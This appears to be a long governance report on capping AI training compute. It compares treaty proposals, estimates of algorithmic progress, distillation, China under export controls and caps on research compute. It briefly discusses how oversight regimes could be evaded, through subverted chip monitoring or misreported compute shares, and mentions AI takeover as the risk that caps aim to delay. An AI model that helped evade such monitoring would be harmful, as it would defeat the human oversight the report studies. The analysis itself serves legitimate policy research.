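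Under the draft, the tests would mainly show when the limits should move. The technical body would know how many FLOP went into each model in the monitored band, so it could measure how far methods had improved. Suppose a score that used to take 10^24 FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10^23. Methods have become four times as efficient, and a run at the 10^24 limit can produce a model that would once have needed 4 × 10^24. To keep the same ceiling on capability, the technical body would have to cut the limit to 2.5 × 10^23. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjusting a cap in this way, using a broad set of tests and keeping a large safety margin while the tests remain imprecise.

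Because runs in the monitored band may use only approved methods, this measurement would pick up gains from better data or from refining those methods, but not gains from a method developed in secret. Capabilities can also arrive in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic. Performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would be just inside the monitored band.

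If a test shows that a limit is too high and waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto. An inspectorate's findings would therefore change the limit for more than 30 days only if both governments accepted them. The draft helps by requiring the technical body to give both governments everything it receives or generates. Other countries might get only a summary of the test results.

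### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed limit on FLOP becomes looser each year as training methods improve. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much computation in about four weeks. Article VIII tries to prevent this by restricting research.

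The paper raises concerns about sudden progress as well as steady improvement. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might also need far less computation than current methods, in which case the limits would hardly matter.

The restricted work includes better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. If states could enforce these rules, which is uncertain, new models under the cap would improve slowly, so once the testers had caught up with the old models, the capabilities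 they had to test would change little.

### Caps of 10^25 and 10^27

Other proposals have higher caps. Chapter 8 of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out a plan to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten list its compute limits alongside those of the other proposals, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The last column of the table again assumes that the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP.

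| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Largest new run compared with the largest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | a thousandth |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | a hundredth |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | equal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | equal on paper |

A cap of 10^25 would also leave existing models as the frontier at first, but new models would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to overtake them instead of a thousandfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues set no separate limit on post-training. If post-training counted as a separate run, developers could use a hundred times as much compute to improve an old model as the MIRI draft allows, and the frontier could advance considerably while the testers were supposed to be catching up.

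Under a cap of 10^27, new models could match the old ones from the start, and every better method would advance the frontier. The worked example used this cap on run size, and at METR's speed it only held the gap constant. If the largest run to date were smaller than 10^27, developers could also keep scaling up until they reached the cap.

The two proposals that cap training runs at 10^27 operations also limit the speed of a computing cluster, and in one of them the speed limit is the tighter rule. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, and at that speed a run of 10^27 would take more than three years. A run of nine months, roughly the longest that makes economic sense according to Epoch AI, would reach about 2.4 × 10^26. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a run of 10^27 would take about four months and the cap on total operations would be the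 effective limit.

### How such a regime could lose its grip

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) takes the MIRI draft as its model of a regime and examines how governments could lose the ability to impose it. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, identifies 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can operate on their own |
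| Difficult to reverse | losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The first two entries in the top row weaken the cap itself. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× a year and argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. Without them, a single consumer chip might eventually train a dangerous model, which would probably make limits on computation unworkable. Inference scaling is less of a threat if dangerous amounts of it need large clusters, because inspectors would already be watching those.

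The other three entries concern models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that no copy survived. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm directly, if it could substantially help to build one that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. Because the definition covers what a model could be modified to do, inspectors have another reason to post-train the models they test.

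In Barnett's table of causes, eight of the other 14 developments can lead directly to a dangerous model, and once one exists, limiting only training is no longer enough. Barnett sees no reliable sign that would warn governments before they passed a point of no return, and therefore advises them to track chips and require reports on capabilities now. Without such a sign, the advice is also hard to check, because no test result could yet show that a government had acted too early.

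### Objections to a cap on computation

The draft treaty would ban new training runs of a size that was already common in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that this would give up benefits and the American lead, but they argue that existing models would stay in use and that arms treaties have set limits below current levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is loose, because AI developers would keep the models they already have. The choice of cap depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance would be enough to justify their limits, but someone who puts the risk far lower has little reason to accept a cap of 10^24 rather than 10^27.

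A cap is also blunt, because training compute is what Heim and Koessler call an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones are not. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for regulators to examine, and would base the developer's obligations on the results. Existing law mostly works this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which obliges its developer to evaluate it and manage the risks. The MIRI draft uses its monitored band as a filter but bans larger runs outright.

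Yet Heim and Koessler accept that regulators can't use capability tests as the first filter, because there is nothing to test until training has begun. They allow precautionary measures based on computation if regulators can lift them later, and the draft's exemptions partly meet that condition. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. This is a reason to keep some limit on computation even where testing is good, but it does not show where the limit should be.

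What to count is also disputed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning used so little computation and partly because developers repeat it too often to count it practically. The first reason has since weakened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, so the draft's broader definition of training fits current practice better.

Critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker have warned that thresholds may soon be obsolete. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, and recommends including a way to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect the link between computation and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The transformer's 7.2× gain shows that the link can also weaken suddenly.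 A 30-day emergency power can deal with a sudden change only if the technical body notices it, and the tests in the monitored band could miss a new method.

The most relevant objection for an inspectorate is that the treaty would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. Barnett kept that assumption a year later, but the time horizon of the strongest models has grown from about two hours to about a working week since August 2025. Scher and colleagues also say that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could substantially automate AI development. The inspectorate would first have to determine whether any existing model can do so, although testers' measurements are weakest at the frontier. If one can, inspectors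 would need to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

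## Algorithmic progress when the training budget is fixed

The slower algorithms improve, the longer a cap on run size holds new models back. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 2× to 60× a year, so under a cap at a hundredth of the largest existing run, new models could take anywhere from thirteen months to ten years to match models trained before the cap. The estimates differ partly because of ordinary uncertainty and partly because researchers have measured different things, some of which a cap would slow far more than others.

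### Two ways to estimate the rate

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from models' release dates, training compute and test scores. Good data are scarce. Developers often keep training compute secret, and models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, so no single benchmark covers a long period.

One method is to pick a score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to those models' compute and release dates. If the first model to reach the score used 10^25 FLOP and a model released a year later used 10^24, the compute needed fell 10× in a year. The line is often fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly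 a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. A simple version is

score = k × log(C × E),

where C is training compute, E is the efficiency of the methods and k is the amount by which scores rise with effective compute. E grows by a constant factor each year, and the fit finds the factor that best explains the data. Ho and colleagues used both methods in 2024 on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the necessary pre-training compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is the familiar figure of about 3× a year.

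*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for the same capability, yet statistical models often assume that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the 2024 result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

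Ho's literature survey includes four main studies of language models: two by Ho's team, one by Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher of MIRI. The rates in the table are per year.

| Study | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6×, with 10× and 20× from two other approaches | 2× to 50× for the main approach |
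| Scher, 2025 | median 16×, weighted average about 60× | 2× to 200× around Scher's overall guess of 20× |

Unlike the 2024 study, the other three include some gains from post-training, but developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to have a reliable trend. Ho's best guess of 10× a year is meant to include all training. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and trusts the general size of the answer more than any one number, partly because separate checks also give a rate of several times a year. In one check, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after about the same pre-training compute, which implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

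### The Transformer against the LSTM

At a rate of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both models are Transformers, and the visible differences between them look too small to explain that gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the unexplained gains.

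They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to perform as well as the new one. In the first set of experiments, they undid one improvement at a time in a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a procedure called ablation. They retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, to make the comparison fair to the older component.

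Most of the improvements were small. A newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, gave a 1.17× gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and newer learning rate schedules made less than 5% difference. The gains also did not multiply when combined. Four changes that should together have given 3.55× gave only 1.33×.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the type of network most language models used before 2017. At this small scale, everything they tested, including the change of network, gave a combined gain of 7.9×. They multiplied this by published estimates for what they could not test: 3× for better data, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units, and 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each piece of text. The total was about 76×, whereas Ho's 2024 rate implies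 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

The second set of experiments may explain much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the results for each network form a straight line, and the Transformer's line is steeper. They extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large run in 2023, and estimated a gain of 352× there from the change of network alone.

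Another scale-dependent improvement came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. This "Chinchilla" rule makes almost no difference to small runs but gave a gain of about 3.7× at the 2023 scale. All the improvements whose effect doesn't depend on scale together gave 2.6×. Multiplying the three factors gives about 3,360× over eleven years, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

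These totals come from a revision of 11 November 2026. The first version had 6,930× by 2023, or 2.23× a year, and 21,400× by 2025. The revision roughly halved the 2023 total but barely changed the annual rate, because a factor of two spread over eleven years is small.

For a cap, the most useful comparison is between growing runs and runs of a fixed size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the 21,400× gain with a gain of only 155× when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. The annual rate implied by the 155× gain depends on the dates used. Hans Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year, while Forethought counts from 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling every 13 months, or about 1.9× a year. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate in an ordinary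 year was much lower than either estimate.

### Why scale dependence would make a cap last longer

If most of the gains depend on scale, much of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress was a side effect of larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow in size but are otherwise identical. Compared with the LSTM, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain is a constant 2×, so the rate of progress is zero. Under a cap, runs would stop growing and the 63% annual gain would disappear.

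*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case. Capability is training compute, T, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to T. With T fixed, capability stops rising at T², however much the algorithms improve. The paper also notes that people who faced a lasting limit on compute might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A cap would therefore change what researchers look for as well as how much they gain from it. Past rates of algorithmic progress come from a period when compute was growing fast, so they may not reflect some of that work.

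Other evidence suggests slow progress at a fixed size. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines a public contest to train a copy of a small GPT-2 model to a set score as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Together with earlier work on GPT-2, the contest implies that the compute required fell by 1.61× a year from 2019 to 2026. The model's size and the data are fixed, so the result hardly reflects gains that depend on scale. Some of the contestants' tricks probably work only at that size, which would make even 1.61× too high for larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the blogger Steven Byrnes, estimates that better architectures and training algorithms have probably brought a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, leaving out the Transformer itself and its correct settings. Byrnes has never trained a language model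 and draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so the estimate adds little independent support.

Fixing the training budget would slow the frontier considerably. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that without a cap, effective compute grows about 10× a year, from chips that are 1.5× cheaper, investment 2.5× larger and algorithms 3× better. If run size were fixed and methods improved 1.6× a year, the frontier would move by 0.2 powers of ten a year instead of 1.0. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* predicts that progress among the leading developers will slow if they have to rely on better methods. In its data, compute grew nearly 5,000×, while shared algorithmic progress contributed 7.5×.

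Forethought concludes that a treaty's hard cap on run size would work better than earlier estimates suggested, and that the case for restricting research, which the MIRI draft bases partly on the 3× figure, is weaker. If governments instead let runs keep growing and tried to suppress new methods, that would work worse than those estimates suggested, because a scale-dependent improvement becomes more obvious with every increase in compute, until even a clumsy version beats the old method.

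### Doubts about the slow estimates

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with at most 10^18 FLOP and LSTMs with less than 10^17, then extended the lines to 10^23, which is 100,000 times the compute of their largest experiment. The result depends on both lines staying straight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest real runs have probably passed 10^26. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for the LSTM. Better settings could narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this but lacked the resources to test it.

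The slow rate of about 1.6× a year also comes from runs a million times smaller than a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A method that is useless at 10^18 may work well at 10^24, and developers under the cap could use it in full. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that depend on scale made very small models worse but matched the baseline as the models grew, while methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. It concludes that limits on hardware would slow progress but could not stop it.

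The gain from mixture-of-experts models may grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed it was 2× at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that found 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP, with the gain still rising in both. Scale dependence therefore matters more than Gundlach and colleagues suggested, which strengthens the case for a cap. It also means that a 10^24 FLOP run has room for gains that small experiments miss.

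Better data is the largest omission. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares improvements in models between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in training text between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive reading, their result implies that most of the progress in those years came from better data.

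The estimated contribution of data depends on which changes are counted and which test is used. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality data gives a 2× to 4× gain when the amount of text stays the same. Counting all changes in data and its use, including training on the correct amount of text without repeating it, raises the GPT-2 gain from about 30× to 300× over seven years, or 2.2× a year. Those figures come from one benchmark, which the newer text may happen to suit. Gundlach finds it more plausible that data explains most of the progress on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

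Developers can still buy or write better training text under a cap on run size. Ho observes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a likelier explanation than methods that depend on scale. But the value of data can also change with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped small training runs but hurt large ones.

None of these experiments covers post-training. Reinforcement learning may work poorly below a certain scale because it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, but Forethought knows of no experiment that establishes how its gains change with compute. The 1.6× annual rate is therefore best treated as a low estimate for pre-training methods alone, and Ho's 10× as a guess for all training during a period of rapid growth in compute. The rate under a cap probably lies between the two.

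### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Scher estimated it using models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with record-low training compute. MIRI reports a weighted average of 1.76 powers of ten a year, or nearly 60×, and a median of 16×. For example, about seven and a half months after Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, its Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40× a year.

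Critics objected that two early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had used unusually large amounts of compute for their scores, so any successor would look efficient. Without them the average falls to 44× and the median stays at 16×. The spread between levels is a stronger objection, since one level gave about 2× a year and another 30,000×, and the average depends heavily on how the levels are weighted. Newer models are also trained with current benchmarks in mind, and many use more computation on each answer, which the comparison leaves out. A critic who made these points still thought 3× too low for catch-up progress, and expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about thirteenfold in a year.

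Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress because followers can learn from existing models. Once one model has a capability, other developers know it is possible and may work out how it was done. They can also train on the stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the teacher's training compute.

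Distillation may also explain why using AI gets cheaper so quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× a year after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. On a test of graduate-level science, prices fell by 31× a year for the highest scores and 1.7× for the lowest. Byrnes attributes most of the 3× to small models learning from ever better large ones. If so, this 3× does not independently confirm the 3× rate for pre-training.

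A small model cannot easily gain a capability from distillation if no teacher has it. Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability level but does not give access to higher levels at the same compute. While older models trained with 10^26 FLOP remain in use, capped developers can distill from them, so the catch-up rate applies. Once capped models match their teachers, the slower rate for new methods at a fixed scale should apply.

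The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because an old model with a very large budget for each question can solve problems that it usually fails, and a new model could train on those solutions. A developer that owns a frontier model can distil it freely, while rivals need an open-weight model or enough access to someone else's service. The 61× difference between developers suggests that a lagging developer with such access could gain a great deal by copying, without discovering anything new.

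A treaty could try to slow distillation by counting the teacher's computation towards the student's cap. Estimates of training compute usually leave this computation out. The MIRI draft's definition of training also excludes it, because the definition covers only processes that change a model's parameters, and writing text for a student doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

### Chinese developers under chip export controls

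The closest real example of progress under a compute limit is China, where American export controls restrict the chips that developers can buy. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much total AI compute as China, and that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Yet Parrack estimates that the American lead in research is only a few months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills in October 2026.

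That lag is about what the shortage of compute would produce by itself. A developer with equally good methods and 3.5 times less compute would be 0.54 powers of ten behind, or a little over five months at the frontier's speed of 1.2 powers of ten a year. The calculation is crude, because a developer's total compute is not the size of its largest run, but it gives no sign that scarcity has pushed Chinese developers to improve their methods much faster than their rivals. They have not fallen steadily further behind either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that their existing hardware is probably enough to find new methods.

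China's case differs from a cap mainly because Chinese developers learn from a frontier that no one has restricted. American companies keep releasing stronger models, which show what is possible and produce outputs that other models can be trained on, a method called distillation. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Ho thinks this is less surprising if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, though Ho also cites an argument that distillation does not explain all of China's catching up. Under a worldwide cap, developers could still learn from the old models, but no one would be training better ones for them to learn from. China's record is therefore a fair guide to how fast capped models would approach the old frontier, but a poor guide to how fast they would go beyond it.

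Export controls also limit the supply of chips rather than the size of a run, so Chinese developers can still train larger models as they acquire more hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that the December 2025 agreement on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip cut the potential gap in chip performance to 3.54×, the same as under the 2022 rules. That figure assumes that the controls work and that no other company sells comparable chips. The paper adds that controls give the restricted country a strong incentive to develop alternatives. A cap on every country would create a similar incentive to get more from each run, including for the leading laboratories.

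### How long a cap of 10^24 would hold

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the largest existing run used 10^26, a round number based on the International AI Safety Report. New models have 100 times less compute, or two powers of ten, so the years until they match the old frontier are

years = 2 / log₁₀(annual rate).

If the largest run used 10^27, as in the earlier comparison of treaty proposals, each result would be half as long again.

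The testers are the same as in the earlier treaty example. They start 0.6 powers of ten behind the old frontier and advance by 0.5 powers of ten a year, so they catch up in about 14 months if the old models do not improve. This catch-up time is the same at any rate of algorithmic progress, as long as the capped models have not overtaken the old ones first. The table gives the three measures of lag three years after the cap begins.

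| Algorithmic progress | Years until capped models match the old frontier | Capability gap after three years | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× a year | about 10 | none | none | none needed |
| 2.23× | 5.7 | none | none | none needed |
| 3× | 4.2 | none | none | none needed |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1 month | no catch-up, the gap is widening |
| 60× throughout | 1.1 | 2.4 | 16 months | no catch-up, the gap is widening |
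| 60× until the match, then 1.6× | 1.1 | none | none | none needed |

With algorithmic progress of 1.6× a year, no new model would exceed the old frontier for more than eight years after the testers caught up. At 2.23× this period would last about four and a half years, and at 3× about three. The testers would also keep pace afterwards in all three cases, since even 3× adds only 0.48 powers of ten a year and the testers add 0.5. In the 3× case, however, the margin is so small that a slight drop in the testers' speed would make them slowly fall behind.

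With 10×, the testers would reach the old frontier ten months before the capped models did. They could use that time to write tasks beyond the ability of any existing model, and would be 0.4 powers of ten ahead when the frontier began to move again. The frontier would then move twice as fast as the testers, erasing their lead about two years and ten months after the cap began. Just over a year later, the gap would be back to its original size. A cap at this rate would therefore give a government only one period of good measurement.

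At 60×, capped models would match the old frontier after about thirteen and a half months, just before the testers reached it. If methods kept improving at that speed, the gap would pass its original size within another six months. The last row is more plausible, because 60× is a catch-up rate that depends on having stronger models to learn from. In that case the testers would catch up soon after capped models matched the old frontier, and then pull ahead. But they would have far more models to test, because by then every developer able to afford a run of 10^24 FLOP could have one as strong as the old frontier.

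The table leaves out gains to the old models from post-training and from more computation per answer. At the 0.4 a year assumed earlier, these gains would lengthen the testers' 14 months to six years, and the capped models would match the old frontier's original level before then at every rate of 2.23× or more. A lead built during the quiet years would also be less certain than calculated, because testers often discover a task's loopholes only when a capable model attempts it.

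Sudden jumps in algorithmic progress are a further risk. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress came mostly from rare changes of architecture, with small refinements in between, and the first version of their paper estimated that the Transformer gave a gain of about 91× at 2017 scale. Another change of that size would use up nearly all of the cap's hundredfold margin at once, even if the average rate over a decade were only 1.6× a year. If it came after capped models had already matched the old frontier, it would move the frontier by almost two orders of magnitude, and testers working at METR's speed would need about four years to cover that distance.

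## A cap on research compute instead of training runs

A cap on the size of training runs leaves researchers free to look for better methods, so how long it stays effective depends on how quickly they find them. They search mostly by experiment, training small models with and without a change to the network or its training data and keeping the change if it helps. These experiments use the same kind of chips as the final training runs. A government could therefore slow both the search for methods and the training by limiting research compute, which is all the computation a developer spends on making its models more capable.

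### What a new method costs to find

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute such experiments have used. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Both companies had published a lot about how they trained these open-weight models and earlier versions. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total FLOP needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips, because some methods need little total computation but many chips at once.

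| Method | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Combined chip speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into units | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | the network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | spreads the training of one model over many chips | almost none | 50 |

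Eight H100s at full speed could repeat all the original Transformer experiments in about an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute. Several of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half. So would a cap of eight H100s, half the number of chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone own without monitoring. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

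Developing new methods has been taking more computation, though. Among the improvements that needed a measurable amount, the FLOP used grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and chip speed grew 2.14× a year. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the rise. If the trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP to develop. A cap at that level might slow progress, and it would still be a tenth to a hundredth of the computation used to train frontier models in 2025.

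Barnett acknowledges gaps that could make the caps' effect larger or smaller than estimated. Published papers leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the earlier work a method builds on, so the methods took more compute than the papers report. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, and they might turn to methods that need less compute. The catalogue also omits post-training and anything that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept to themselves. Finally, the count treats every improvement as equally valuable. The Transformer falls well under both caps, yet it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Measured by gains instead of by number, the caps would have held back less than half of the progress.

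### Moving compute from research to customers

Barnett's caps are small and absolute, whereas the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed in November 2026 to cap the share of a developer's computation that can go to research. The proposal, by Larsen and Dean, would start with disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and on which model or data. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also serves safety. The category covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, making and filtering data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI agents for any of these.

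The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean also want each report to give the company's method, any discrepancies that remain, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. They would publish it where false reporting carries a penalty, first as part of the safety framework that developers file under California's SB 53 law and later in financial disclosures. An outside auditor would check it. Regulation could then push the research share down, as in their example:

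| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some customer traffic also feeds back into training, and counting it brings the capabilities share to 66% before and 20% after.

Developers have begun to publish figures of this kind without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research the company's AI does, how well staff oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors would have to establish that the chips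 they can see did what the company reported and that the company has no other chips. Larsen and Dean doubt that their basic method could withstand a company under strong pressure to mislead, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a developer that reports 15% could be at 21%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that must find more compute for safety work and can take it from its customers or from capabilities research. At Gan's baseline settings, taking it from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts research. But taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so such a rule might make models safer without making it any easier for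 an inspectorate to keep up.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on the capabilities share from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up a more lasting regime. In August Lifland and colleagues had modelled a tighter rule, which left 5% for capabilities research once AI could do all of a company's software engineering. They assumed that insights from safety research would be worth another 5%, and tested the rule in the group's forecasting model using two members' median expectations.

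The size of the delay depends heavily on the cap being a share of the developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, its best-documented case, has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Fifteen per cent of that is 255,000, over 30,000 times the eight H100s in Barnett's test. Such a cap would hardly rule out any particular experiment, but it would limit a developer to running about 255 experiments at once of the kind that Barnett projects for 2028. The limit also rises as the developer buys chips. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% is a 4.4× reduction, which 11 months of growth would reverse if research compute grows at the 5× a year of frontier training runs. That is close to the year that Larsen and Dean expect.

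Lifland and colleagues dislike that a constant share provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have it later, when the risk is greater and stronger models could help with safety research. Testers might prefer the early time because they are already behind.

### When AI does the research

A developer short of chips might make up for lost experiments if AI systems can supply more and better ideas. The best outside evidence on how far AI has sped up research comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic invited METR to do so, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Over 11 weeks, its staff studied benchmark results for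 released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

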